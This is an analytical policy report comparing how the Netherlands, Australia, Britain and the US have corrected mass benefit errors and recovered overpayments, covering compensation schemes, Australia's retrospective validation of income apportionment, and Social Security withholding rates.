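The flat payment gave people money without making them prove again what had happened years before. It also let the service pay parents before their full assessment, which for some took until late 2025. The argument against it is that €30,000 gives people with small or doubtful claims a strong reason to apply. The number of applicants rose from about 31,000 in April 2021 to more than 68,000 at the end of 2023, though publicity and growing trust may explain part of the increase. Every applicant was entitled to a full assessment, so each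 weak claim lengthened the wait for parents who had lost far more than €30,000.

Those parents can ask for compensation for further damage, such as the loss of a job, a home or their health. For years the main route was the Commissie Werkelijke Schade (CWS), a committee that examines what each parent actually lost. It can handle about 900 cases a year. At that rate, its February 2026 queue of about 9,000 parents would have taken ten years to clear. The Ministerie van Financiën said the committee's method had never been meant for such numbers.

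In January 2025 a committee led by Van Dam advised the government to replace the various procedures with two simpler ones, both using the same fixed sums, and the government agreed. Parents can now tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which works out their damages from it. Or they can list their losses on MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), a government website that opened in December 2025. They can ask for an individual calculation only after using one of these procedures.

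| | Fixed sums | Individual calculation |
|---|---|---|
| What the parent must show | That an event, such as losing a job, plausibly happened | That the event happened and that the benefit problems plausibly caused it |
| How the service sets the amount | A standard sum for each type of event | An estimate of this parent's own loss |
| What happens if the parent dislikes the result | She can ask for an individual calculation | She cannot return to the fixed offer |

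The ministry expects that many parents who ask for an individual calculation will receive less than their fixed offer, because the calculation does not assume that the benefit problems caused their losses. It wants parents to choose it only if the standard sums clearly do not fit, for example after a business bankruptcy or a long loss of income through illness. Without the rule against returning to the fixed offer, every parent would have a reason to try both. But the rule makes the individual calculation risky for the parents with the most complicated losses, who would have to give up a guaranteed sum to find out what a more careful estimate would give them.

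Fixed-sum settlements through SGH have averaged about €76,000 on top of the basic compensation. With payments that large, it is hard to defend assuming that the benefit problems caused everything that went wrong for a parent who repaid very little. In July 2025 the government therefore dropped this assumption from the fixed-sum procedures for parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years, or whose repayment demand the service quickly reversed.

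At first SGH judged these cases one by one, and MijnHerstel could not process them. In March 2026 the ministry announced that the service will again assume a connection if it stopped the parent's benefit while she was still using childcare, if it took at least 12 months to restore any of her entitlement, or if her income was at or below subsistence level. Other parents must explain why a small repayment had such a large effect.

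This is a sensible middle course. A family on a minimum income can lose its home over €1,500, but this rarely happens to a family with two good salaries. Checking income and dates is also much quicker than reconstructing someone's life. However, the government introduced this test only for further damage, after it had paid nearly all of the €30,000 sums. If it had applied a similar test to the flat payment in 2020, it could have given the full amount at once to parents with large debts or low incomes and a smaller amount to the rest.

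Settling claims with fixed sums has also been slower than the government hoped. SGH was supposed to produce 14,000 settlements in 2025 but produced just over 1,300. By September 2026 it was closing about 300 claims a month and needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). MijnHerstel can make an offer within about a month, and SGH takes about three times as long, yet four in five parents choose SGH. Parents whom the tax authority once treated as fraudsters may have good reasons to prefer telling their story to someone outside it.

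### The programme's own deadlines

The government set aside the old deadlines and then had to introduce new ones.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Applying for recognition as a victim | End of 2023 |
| Applying as a former partner without an invitation | 3 June 2025 |
| Applying for further damage | Before 1 April 2026, or six months after the full assessment becomes final, if that is later |
| Choosing between SGH and MijnHerstel | Six months after applying for further damage |
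| Applying for practical support from abroad | 1 September 2027, under the government's plans |

A royal decree set the deadline of 1 April 2026. Its explanatory note in Staatsblad's *Besluit van 10 februari 2026 tot vaststelling van het tijdstip* (2026) says parents should have at least three months to decide once they know what they can claim, counted from the opening of the two websites in late 2025. Parents only had to register by 1 April and could supply evidence later. Those already in the CWS queue did not need to register again. The later deadline applies to parents whose full assessment became final after 1 October 2025, including those still waiting for the result of an objection or appeal.

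The government argued that without a deadline it could not plan the work or finish by the end of 2027. About 19,000 parents had applied by mid-March 2026. Another 286 applied in April and May, after the deadline, and the service considers whether each had a good excuse. The small number of late applications suggests that the deadline stopped few people who knew about the scheme and wanted to use it. It does not show how the deadline affected parents who had lost contact with the authorities or could not face another procedure. According to the progress report, a large share of victims cannot get through the process without help, often because of mental illness, poor literacy or a lack of digital skills.

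In a smaller scheme for people it had wronged over housing, healthcare and child benefits, the service already knew who they were and contacted them itself. For childcare benefit, it had records of the amounts it had reclaimed but no list of the people it had treated with bias or too harshly, so it relied on parents to come forward.

Decisions made within the programme are also once again treated as final if parents do not object. After courts ruled that an application covered every year a parent wanted assessed, a member of parliament asked what would happen to people with similar cases who had not objected. The state secretary replied that the service could in principle assume they agreed with their decisions, because objecting was easy and they could get subsidised legal help. This argument is much stronger than it was in 2014, when the highest court was rejecting nearly identical appeals,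 but it still depends on parents realising that the service had left out a year.

In October 2026 the government proposed further changes to the act. These would define the steps and time limits for municipal support more clearly and align the rules for parents abroad with those for parents in the Netherlands (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

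### What the operation costs

The state had spent about €6.9 billion on the operation by the end of 2025. That averages about €158,000 per recognised victim, nearly four times the average basic compensation.

The Tweede Kamer's list of answers does not divide the €6.9 billion between families and running costs. Basic compensation accounts for a little over €1.7 billion. Debt relief comes to nearly €1.3 billion, although some of the cancelled public debts may not count as spending. Payments to children add about €0.8 billion, if the average of €7,000 applies to everyone paid. These three items make up a little over half of the total. The rest includes compensation for further damage and support from municipalities as well as staff, so it is not all overhead.

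The government has budgeted about €4.3 billion for the years from 2026, and the state secretary gave a clearer breakdown of this money. About 55 per cent is for further damage and 20 per cent for other payments and support. The remaining 25 per cent, or roughly €1.1 billion, is for running the schemes. The recovery organisation employed the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff in January 2025 and 1,562 a year later.

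The total budget is about €11.3 billion. It was €11.6 billion until the ministry returned about €0.3 billion it had not spent in 2025. The ministry expects to need most of that money later.

The government still aims to finish financial compensation by the end of 2027, but by October 2026 that no longer seemed likely. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that Palmen told parliament a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

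### Disability benefits: correcting only the amount

In 2024 another mass error came to light in the Netherlands, this time in disability benefits. UWV, the agency that pays them, had made mistakes calculating people's former wages, which determine how much they receive. Its correction programme focused on awards from 2020 to 2024, whereas the childcare operation went back to 2005. UWV promised to pay arrears to people it had underpaid and not to reclaim past overpayments caused by its own mistakes.

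UWV's task is much narrower. It can recalculate a benefit from wage records without deciding whether an official was biased or whether a smaller payment led someone to lose their home. That should make each case cheaper to correct, but arrears alone do not compensate a person who fell into debt while the benefit was too low. The automatic check also has a starting year, so someone whose award dates from 2019 may have the same error and fall outside it.

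## Australia's income apportionment debts, 2020 to 2026: changing the law to fit past decisions

Australia's government found a wage error that might affect 5.5 million benefit debts and decided not to recalculate them. The Dutch agency UWV, by contrast, began to recalculate people's benefits when it found mistakes in how it had used their wages. In December 2025 Australia's Parliament made the faulty method lawful as far back as 1991, and the government offered people up to A$600 for each affected debt.

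### One payslip, two fortnights

Until December 2020, Centrelink generally had to count wages in the benefit fortnight in which a person earned them. Employers' pay periods often started and ended on different days from the benefit fortnights, and many payslips did not show which days someone had worked. Centrelink therefore used a method called income apportionment, which spread the wages evenly over every day in the pay period and counted each day's share in the benefit fortnight that included that day.

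The Department of Social Services' *Validation of the historical use of income apportionment*, a guide for staff, gives the example of Duncan, a student with a café job in 1998. Duncan's payslip showed A$700 for two weeks. Twelve of those 14 days fell in one benefit fortnight and two in the next. Centrelink spread the pay evenly at A$50 a day, so it counted A$600 in the first fortnight and A$100 in the second.

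The effect depended on when Duncan had really worked. Suppose recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that.

| | Wages in first fortnight | Wages in second fortnight | Total benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrelink's assumption | A$600 | A$100 | A$225 |
| Duncan worked only in the first fortnight | A$700 | Nothing | A$275 |
| Duncan also worked in the last two days | A$550 | A$150 | A$200 |

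If Duncan worked only in the first fortnight, apportionment left the benefit A$50 too high overall. If Duncan also earned A$150 in the last two days, apportionment left the benefit A$25 too low, and a later review could have treated that A$25 as a debt.

Apportionment spread the income on a single payslip, usually supplied by the recipient, over the days it covered. Robodebt averaged up to a year's income, so its errors were generally much larger. But in both cases Centrelink assigned wages to particular days without evidence that the person had worked on them.

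### How the practice turned out to be unlawful

Nobody has established when apportionment began, but officials told a Senate committee that it went back to at least 1991 and that they did not know the original reason for it. In 2003 Parliament added a section to the Social Security Act that spread a person's income evenly over the days of the fortnight in which they earned it. Staff took this as permission to spread the income on a payslip over two or more fortnights, according to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025), which inquired into the bill that later validated the practice.

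Income apportionment ended on 7 December 2020, largely as a side effect of a new law meant to simplify reporting, which required Centrelink to count wages when employers paid them. Two months earlier, senators had begun asking how Centrelink used payslips for older debts. In early 2021 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected apportionment in several cases and accepted it in others.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, stopped raising and reviewing the affected debts in mid-2021 but kept collecting them until October 2023, so for more than two years people could be repaying debts that the agency would not review. It paused collection two months after the Commonwealth Ombudsman publicly declared income apportionment unlawful.

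The government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions between May 2018 and May 2023 had involved apportionment, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), a briefing for members of parliament. In November 2023, two people were serving custodial sentences in affected cases. Prosecutors had withdrawn all the active cases by early December.

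### What a correction would have involved

The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimated that the 5.5 million debts belonged to about 3 million people and totalled A$4.4 billion. The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had fully repaid about 97 per cent of them. Staff could not tell which debts had involved apportionment without opening each file.

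Services Australia therefore took a sample of 970 debts that involved wages. It had used apportionment in 614 of them and had enough information to recalculate 409. Recalculation lowered 272 of these debts, raised 126 and left 11 unchanged. Only 29 fell to zero or below, so more than 90 per cent of the people still owed something. The median change was less than A$100, although the median debt was only A$330.

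This is reasonable evidence that most of the errors were small, but the Parliamentary Library pointed out that only about 5 per cent of the recalculations used records of the exact days worked. In most of the others, staff counted the wages in the fortnight when the person received them, so they were mainly comparing one approximation with another.

The main sample of ordinary debts also understates what some people lost. Services Australia separately recalculated 42 debts that had gone to the tribunal. Those that went down fell by an average of A$608, compared with A$194 in the main sample. People who appeal probably have larger and longer-running debts than most, but a correction also matters most to them.

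The department compared six options. Its cost estimates covered the time that individuals, businesses and charities would spend over ten years, but left out refunds and government staff costs. Senior officials also scored each option for fairness and speed.

| Option | Cost in other people's time | Main drawback, according to the department | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None added | About 160,000 debts and reviews stay on hold indefinitely | −3 |
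| Waive every debt that might be affected | Saves A$18.2 million | Refunds of about A$4 billion, much of it money people had owed | −1 |
| Recalculate every affected debt | A$1,422 million | Thousands of staff needed for years, and about a third of debts go up | −8 |
| Validate the old decisions | A$2.8 million | Some people stay bound by debts that were too high | +1 |
| Validate, and waive up to A$200 of each paused debt | Saves A$0.8 million | Nothing for people who had already repaid | +1 |
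| Validate, and pay people who apply | A$58.7 million | People have to come forward | +2 |

The case against recalculating every affected debt is strong. A simple debt takes about 7.5 hours to recalculate and a complex one 30 hours. Even at 7.5 hours each, the roughly 3.5 million affected debts would have taken about 26 million hours. Services Australia would also have had to send employers and banks about 2.6 million requests for old records, many of which no longer exist.

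The case against a general waiver depends more on judgement. The department thought it unfair to refund people who had really been overpaid when other debtors still had to pay. It also marked the waiver down as slow, because staff would have to find millions of former recipients. But it gave the payment scheme a good mark for speed, and staff might not finish processing those claims until June 2029.

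Officials put the cost of doing nothing at A$196 million a year, assuming that each paused case reduced someone's quality of life by 0.5 per cent. This was also selective, because they put no such figure on the distress of people who would have to start paying again. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025), the government's reviewer rated the work "adequate", the second-lowest of four grades, and wanted fuller estimates of costs and benefits.

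The six options did not include recalculating a debt only when someone asked, with a promise not to increase it. That would have let people with large errors get the right amount without reopening everyone else's old files. It would still have been expensive if hundreds of thousands of people had asked, but the comparison should have included it.

### What Parliament changed

The government chose to validate the past decisions and offer a payment scheme. Under the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, no earlier decision is invalid "merely because" Centrelink apportioned someone's wages. The rule took effect on 5 December 2025 and covers work between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020. A person can still challenge a debt for another reason, such as a wrong wage figure.

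The 2025 Act also sets out how staff must calculate debts from that period in future. If they know in which fortnight the person earned the wages, they must use that fortnight. If they know only the pay period, they apportion. If they know neither, they count the wages when the person received them. Staff can therefore still use the old method on the 148,000 debts whose collection they had paused, and on about 87,000 possible overpayments they had not yet investigated.

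Parliament excluded Robodebt from the validation, but it is unclear which debts the exclusion covers. The Parliamentary Library thought apportionment had probably affected many of the payslip-based debts that the 2021 Robodebt settlement left out, but could not tell whether the exclusion covered them. If apportionment did affect those debts, the people who owed them may be able to claim under the new scheme.

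Despite the validation, people keep any claim they already had under the "general law" (law made by judges rather than by statute), and the Federal Court must treat the claim as if the 2025 Act did not exist. One example could be a claim for the return of money taken without legal authority. Parliament may have preserved these claims because Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property. But few people will sue over A$100, and anyone who accepts a payment from the scheme gives up the right to sue.

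The scheme covers debts for periods between 20 September 2003 and 6 December 2020. The minister for social services, Tanya Plibersek, told parliament that the scheme would repay debts under A$200 in full. It would pay A$200 on debts of up to A$2,000, A$400 on debts of up to A$5,000, and A$600 on larger debts.

Because the payment is for each debt, someone with five debts of A$300 can receive A$1,000, while someone with a single A$15,000 debt receives A$600. For a typical debt, A$200 is more than a recalculation would give, but people with large errors in their debts do badly. People whose debts would have gone up on recalculation are also paid.

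Applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*. People who could not apply because of special circumstances may get another year. The department expected about 900,000 people to apply over 1.6 million debts, and expected to find that about 600,000 of those debts had not involved apportionment. That would leave about a million debts that lead to a payment, out of roughly 3.5 million affected debts, some of which are too old to qualify.

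Parliament treated very small debts more generously. Since 20 March 2026 Centrelink has had to waive any debt below A$250, a threshold that rises with inflation. Under the old A$200 threshold, Centrelink could still collect debts of A$50 or more by deducting them from a person's benefit.

On the same day, Parliament also waived every potential debt under A$250 that Centrelink had on record but had not yet raised. The government expected the two changes to remove about 1.2 million small debts in the 2025–26 financial year. Nobody had to apply, and many of the people affected probably never knew that Centrelink might have pursued them.

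Another change helps people whose partners forced them to lie. Previously, if an abusive partner made a woman report his fortnightly income as A$500 instead of A$3,500, Centrelink could not waive her debt for special circumstances, because she had knowingly given false information. Centrelink can now waive it if her conduct was "justified in the circumstances". Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, feared that this condition would become another obstacle for victims and wanted it removed.

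### The dispute over validation

The government argued that apportionment had been an honest mistake based on real payslips. The Department of Social Services added in *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* that the method had saved recipients from unreasonable paperwork. Plibersek told parliament that recalculating the debts would distress people and divert billions of dollars from services for those who needed help now.

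These are good reasons not to reopen every file, but weaker reasons to make the old decisions lawful, since the government could have left the files closed and still corrected a debt when someone challenged it. The Parliamentary Library noted that the official explanation of the bill gave no justification for legislating retrospectively. Anglicare Australia, a charity network, objected that validating the old decisions would deny people proper consideration of their cases and damage confidence in the rule of law.

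The department's weakest argument was that apportionment must have been reasonable because it had gone "largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". Recipients could hardly challenge a calculation they did not know about, and Services Australia found the method difficult to explain when it tested explanatory letters on members of the public.

The payment scheme's starting date is also hard to defend. The department chose September 2003 because apportionment was clearly unlawful for most benefits from then on. But the government accepted that the method had conflicted with the law since 1991. Someone with a debt from 1999 can therefore no longer argue that the debt was unlawful, and gets no payment in return.

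Other objections concerned the terms. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare charities, asked the government to waive the paused debts, increase the payments and allow more time to apply. Anglicare expected people on low incomes to feel they had to accept whatever the government offered. The Ombudsman was concerned that the bill did nothing about wrongful prosecutions.

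The Senate committee still recommended that the bill pass, according to the inquiry page of the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs. Amendments that would have restored a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts failed.

### Matthew Chaplin's A$806.16

While Parliament was changing the law, Matthew Chaplin, a former student, was asking the courts what the old law had required. His case, *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (High Court of Australia, 2026), concerned youth allowance, a benefit for students and young jobseekers. Between July 2014 and June 2015 he received A$2,804.02 of it while working irregular shifts at a grocery store. He reported his pay after tax when he should have reported it before tax. Centrelink learned of the difference from the tax office in 2019 and demanded A$911.98.

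Chaplin's payslips ran from Monday to Sunday, while his benefit fortnights ended on a Wednesday. He earned A$473.55 for the week of 4 to 10 August 2014, but nobody could establish whether he had worked before or after the fortnight ended on 6 August. He argued that wages belonged to the fortnight in which he earned them, and that the department could not count them at all if it could not identify that fortnight. The department wanted to count them when he received them.

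A Federal Court judge, Geoffrey Kennett, had agreed with Chaplin in a 2025 dissent. He thought the statute must give each person one correct entitlement, which could not "wax and wane" with the evidence officials had. The argument is strong when a debt is old, because without a single correct entitlement the amount may depend on which records have survived.

In June 2026 all five High Court judges rejected it. The statute said that income "is to be taken into account" in the fortnight when a person first earned, derived or received it. The judges could not accept that Parliament had meant officials to ignore wages they knew someone had received just because the exact working days were uncertain. If officials cannot tell when a person earned the money, they must count it in the fortnight in which they are satisfied the person received it. On that basis Chaplin owed A$806.16.

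The judges' ruling gives some support to the government's claim that most people would still owe money after a lawful calculation. But it also confirms that a lawful calculation needed only the dates people were paid, not a record of every shift, so recalculating a debt on request would often have been possible. The judges did not approve apportionment or decide whether the 2025 Act was valid, and they mentioned the Act only in a footnote.

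The ruling probably also limits what people can win in the lawsuits that Parliament preserved. If Chaplin had succeeded, wages that nobody could date would have been left out of the calculation, and many old debts would have shrunk or disappeared. Most claims may instead be worth about as much as the difference in his case, A$105.82, which is less than the A$200 the scheme pays on a debt of that size.

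*High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026), by Chaplin's lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, called on the government to contact everyone who had repaid an affected debt or was still repaying one. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) warned that people facing old debts may no longer have the records they need to respond. The department's secretary, Lye (2026), gave a telephone number for people with questions and said they could apply to the scheme. Most of the debts have already been repaid, and more than half belong to people who no longer receive benefits, so many of those affected have little reason to look for the scheme.

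### Britain's Carer's Allowance

In Britain, officials made the opposite mistake and averaged earnings too little. Carer's Allowance goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person. A carer who earns even slightly more than a weekly limit loses the whole week's payment, so how officials treat irregular wages can decide whether a carer is paid.

Suppose the limit is £151, and a carer earns £100 one week and £200 the next. Her average is £150, so if officials average her wages, she keeps the allowance for both weeks. If they look at each week separately, she loses the whole allowance for the second week, which was £81.90 in 2024–25. If this continues for years without anyone telling her, she can end up owing thousands of pounds.

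In November 2025 an independent review led by Liz Sayce, a former head of the charity Disability Rights UK, found that the benefits department's guidance on averaging had not reflected the law correctly for about ten years. The government agreed to reassess about 200,000 cases and expected about 26,000 carers to have a debt reduced, cancelled or refunded.

On those figures, staff will open nearly eight files for every one they correct. That is tolerable for Britain's 200,000 cases, particularly when a single mistake could repeatedly cost a carer a whole week's allowance. It would be much harder to justify for Australia's 5.5 million debts, where the typical error is below A$100. But Britain plans to give carers what the law allowed them at the time, rather than changing that law retrospectively as Australia did.

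### Jobseekers whose payments a computer cancelled

Another Australian error cut off people's benefits. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers can lose their payments if they miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the computer system went on cancelling payments automatically. The Ombudsman found that the system had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024.

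According to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026), the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, recommended a compensation scheme in August 2025, and a second report found failings in the government's approach to compensation. The number of people affected is small enough for staff to examine every case. Paying only the missing benefit would not compensate for much of the harm, since a person who loses their only income may miss a rent payment within weeks.

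The government had paused the penalties for more than two years. In late October 2026 it resumed cancelling the payments of people who do not get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks. It also resumed suspending payments to people who refuse suitable work or fail to start a job they have accepted. Welfare groups had asked it to wait because they believed legal problems remained and the safeguards were inadequate.

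## Social Security overpayment recovery, 2022 to 2026

Most Social Security overpayments start with a real change, such as a new job, a marriage or a growing bank balance, that the Social Security Administration (SSA) learns about or acts on late. By contrast, Michigan and Australia, relying on automated systems, often accused people of hiding income they had never had. A Social Security debt grows until SSA corrects the payments. Since early 2024, the agency has made three changes to how fast it recovers the money.

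### How a debt builds up

People on disability insurance can work for a trial period without losing benefits. After that, they generally lose benefits if they earn more than a monthly limit, which in 2026 is $1,690 for people who aren't blind (Arshad, 2026, *Social Security billed her $11,681 for overpayments made when she was 13*). Suppose a woman has finished her trial period, takes a job at $2,000 a month and keeps receiving $1,500 a month in benefits. If SSA stops the payments after one month, she owes $1,500. If it learns about the job from tax data a year later, she owes $18,000. If she reports the job at once but SSA takes two years to process her report, she owes $36,000.

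NewsNation's *Social Security backlog leads to $1 billion in improper payments* describes a mistake in one disability recipient's payments. When SSA learned of it in June 2021, it had overpaid the recipient by $9,000 over four months. By the time staff dealt with it, the overpayment had reached about $62,000.

SSA's eight processing centers, which handle the more complex changes, had 5.2 million pending actions in February 2024. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reported that auditors sampled 139 of them and found that 102 had waited at least 300 days, including 60 that had waited at least 500. The auditors estimated that wrong payments would have totaled about $534 million if staff had acted at the earliest opportunity, and that delay roughly doubled the total to $1.1 billion, including underpayments.

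Staff and computers also get the calculations wrong. In May 2022 the agency's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) estimated that effective controls could have prevented about 73,000 overpayments of insurance benefits, totaling more than $368 million, or about $5,000 each. Arshad writes that SSA's systems could not calculate payments in some situations, and that employees who did the work by hand lacked a comprehensive tool. Simplifying the calculations would require legislation, because the Social Security Act prescribes them.

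In January 2025 Congress repealed the special formula for people with certain government pensions. The formula had caused about $931 million of overpayments in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 35 per cent of all overpayments due to insurance calculations, according to SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration’s Compliance with the Payment Integrity Information Act* (2026).

In SSI, the means-tested programme, savings are a bigger problem than calculation errors. A single person with more than $2,000 in countable savings is ineligible, and the limit does not rise with inflation. SSA checks bank accounts when people apply and at periodic reviews, but 78 per cent of the overpayments involving accounts in 2024 came from changes after those checks.

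### How much is the agency's fault

SSA estimated that it overpaid $32.8 billion in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, of which $13.6 billion was insurance benefits and $19.2 billion was SSI. SSI is a far smaller programme, and the Congressional Research Service put overpayments in 2022 at 8 per cent of SSI spending, compared with 0.5 per cent of insurance spending. SSA also underpaid people by about $2.5 billion that year.

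These estimates come from samples, so a few cases can change them greatly. In the 2024 review, one case in which SSA failed to reduce a benefit to account for workers' compensation added $85 million to the national estimate.

SSA records each debt with a code for its cause. SSA OIG's *Overpayments Assessed in Fiscal Years 2020 Through 2023* (2025) summarises the codes in 5% of the records.

| Recorded cause | Insurance benefits | SSI |
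|---|---|---|
| The recipient reported a change late or not at all | 72% | 85% |
| Computation or other error | 9% | 2% |
| Moving another debt onto this record | 11% | – |
| Unspecified or undetermined | 7% | 13% |
| Other codes | 1% | – |

On these figures, the agency's own mistakes are a minor cause, even after excluding the 11 per cent that only moves existing debts. But the codes probably understate the agency's part, because they record the event that made a payment wrong and not how long staff took to deal with it. A debt that grew for two years while the case waited in a queue can still count as unreported work. Some people also lawfully keep their disability benefits while they appeal against losing them, and owe the money back if they lose.

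In SSA's regular sample reviews, staff interview recipients and rework everything except the medical decision. For retirement and survivors' benefits, the leading causes of overpayment in these reviews were family relationships, calculations and earnings records, and SSA has a good deal of control over the last two. Calculations matter more in the reviews than in the codes, possibly because a miscalculation that nobody notices never becomes a debt. KFF Health News' *Social security chief orders broad review of benefit overpayments* (2023) reports that SSA attributes many overpayments to its own errors or lapses.

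Late reporting probably starts most of the debts, and slow processing makes many of them larger. A fair rule on who should pay would require an estimate of how much of the money owed comes from each cause, which nobody seems to have made.

### Notices, appeals and waivers

After calculating an overpayment, SSA sends a notice that should explain the debt and the person's right to appeal or ask for a waiver. Since June 2024 its policy has been to wait 90 days before starting recovery, instead of 60. The wait helps only people who know what they can do in that time. SSA OIG's *Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance Overpayment Notices* (2026) reports that for 46 per cent of the overpayments reviewed, SSA did not send a notice that met its own policy. Some notices did not explain how and when the overpayment arose, some left out the right to appeal or seek a waiver, and some gave the wrong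 amount.

SSA OIG's *Processing Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance Overpayments* (2025) reviewed a random sample of 200 insurance debts above $1,000 from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and found that seven should never have existed. SSA had collected four of those seven without returning the money.

One of the four came from the same mistake as Robodebt. A recipient had worked for part of 2021, and an employee correctly recorded his earnings and found that he was entitled to his benefits. The computer then spread the earnings evenly over the year, including months when he had not worked, and created a debt of $4,639. He did not appeal, and SSA took the money from his benefits in 2023.

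The auditors estimated from the four cases that SSA had collected about 20,000 debts, worth $196 million, that people did not owe. Four cases are a weak basis for a national figure, but they show that the error Michigan and Australia made on a mass scale also occurs in an agency where employees still do much of the work. SSA also set six of the 200 debts too low, by about $49,000 altogether.

An appeal can be resolved quickly once SSA reviews it. In April 2023 an employee's mistake created a false debt of $104,189, and SSA withheld $61,000 that it owed the recipient. The recipient appealed on 9 June, SSA deleted the debt that month, and the money arrived in July. But policy sets no deadline for answering requests, and in 17 of the 200 cases people had waited between 6 and 31 months for a decision or were still waiting. In six other cases SSA started collecting while a request was pending.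 One person asked for a waiver in June 2022, the employee did not record the request, and SSA's computer system automatically withheld the full $2,034 from the August and September benefits.

The auditors estimated that almost 44,000 debts had an undecided appeal, waiver request or request for an explanation. They did not count the three separately or say how many waivers SSA grants, so it is hard to know how much the waiver protects people in practice.

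In March 2024 the SSA commissioner, Martin O'Malley, announced that recipients would no longer have to prove they were not at fault for an overpayment. Instead, SSA would have to find evidence that they were. For example, if a man says he phoned SSA about his new job and the agency has no record of the call, he will probably lose if the burden of proof is on him, but he has a good chance if it is on SSA.

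O'Malley did this through guidance to staff but did not change the regulation on fault, so a successor could reverse it without a formal rule change. When someone asks for a waiver of $2,000 or less, staff still presume that the person was not at fault unless there was fraud, similar fault or a cashed duplicate cheque. The limit was $1,000 until May 2024. It is unclear whether staff still follow the 2024 approach for larger debts.

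### How much SSA takes each month

If the person does not appeal, seek a waiver or repay in full, SSA usually withholds the money from later benefits. The table shows how each default withholding rate affects someone with an insurance benefit of $1,500 a month and a debt of $9,000.

| Default rate | When SSA adopted it | Taken each month | Left each month | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The rule until March 2024; announced again in March 2025 | $1,500 | Nothing | 6 months |
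| 10% | March 2024 | $150 | $1,350 | 5 years |
| 50% | Late April 2025 | $750 | $750 | 1 year |

The 50 per cent rate was still in use in September 2026, when CBS News' *Social Security overpaid a woman by $35,000* reported on a woman in her mid-seventies. SSA had told her to repay within 30 days or lose half her benefit each month.

People can ask for a different rate, and SSA withholds the full benefit if fraud or similar fault contributed to the debt, as the Empire Justice Center notes. In SSI, a federal statute generally limits withholding to 10 per cent of the person's monthly income. Someone who lives on $900 a month from SSI repays $90 a month, so a $9,000 debt takes more than eight years to repay. The rate for Social Security insurance benefits is agency policy, so SSA could change it from 10 to 100 to 50 per cent within a few weeks.

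SSA has good reasons to recover overpayments. Workers and employers pay into the trust funds that cover everyone's insurance benefits, and the law requires the agency to correct overpayments. It recovered $4.9 billion across the two programmes in the 2023 fiscal year and still had $23 billion outstanding at the end of that year. It charges no interest on overpayments, so a slow repayment plan is in effect a free loan.

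The argument is stronger for older beneficiaries. If the woman who owes $35,000 receives $1,500 a month, withholding 50 per cent of her benefit would clear the debt in just under four years, while withholding 10 per cent would take more than 19 years, and she would probably die before repaying it all.

The argument is much weaker for the $9,000 debt. If the person lives another five years, the trust funds get the same $9,000 at either rate, apart from the lost interest, while the recipient's income falls by half at one rate and a tenth at the other. Most of the gain from the higher rate must therefore come from people who are old or owe a great deal, yet the default applies to everyone. (None of this applies to SSI, which general taxation pays for.)

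SSA's accounts also overstate how much it collects. SSA reported recovering more than $5 billion by withholding insurance benefits in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but SSA OIG estimated that about $904 million of that was never collected. When employees removed a debt from a person's record, the computer often recorded it as repaid. In one case, SSA accepted a man's proof that he had never received workers' compensation, and its system then showed that he had repaid $129,378 in a single day.

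### Tax refunds and wages

SSA cannot withhold benefits from people who no longer receive any. If they stop paying for 30 days, the debt generally counts as delinquent, and SSA can ask the Treasury to take their federal tax refunds and some other federal and state payments. It can also order an employer to hand over up to 15 per cent of a worker's disposable pay.

The Congressional Research Service wrote in October 2024 that SSA could seize refunds for any debt that became delinquent after 19 May 2002, so some of the debts were more than twenty years old. SSA did not start taking wages for a debt that had been delinquent for more than ten years, though it could continue if it had started earlier. These limits restrict how SSA collects, but the debt stays on the record, and the agency can withhold benefits if the person claims them later.

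Temi Aina learned of her debt when a tax refund failed to arrive. SSA had overpaid on her father's record for four years starting in 2005, when she was 13, and it said she owed $11,681. It billed her brother too. While she disputed the debt, the agency kept two refunds totaling about $1,000 and told her it would take part of her wages. With a legal aid lawyer's help, she got the remaining balance waived in July 2021.

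By 2024, SSA generally did not use these tools for debts from before a person turned 18, so someone in Aina's position should now keep her refund. She would still owe the money unless she got a waiver. A bill introduced in November 2026 would stop SSA from charging children for such debts.

### Small debts and the debts of the dead

In May 2026 the auditors reported on a sample of 250 small insurance debts. They judged that SSA should not have pursued 50 of them, because collecting probably cost more than the debts were worth. SSA had spent about $14,492 (about $290 per debt) pursuing those 50 debts, which totalled $8,129 (an average of $163).

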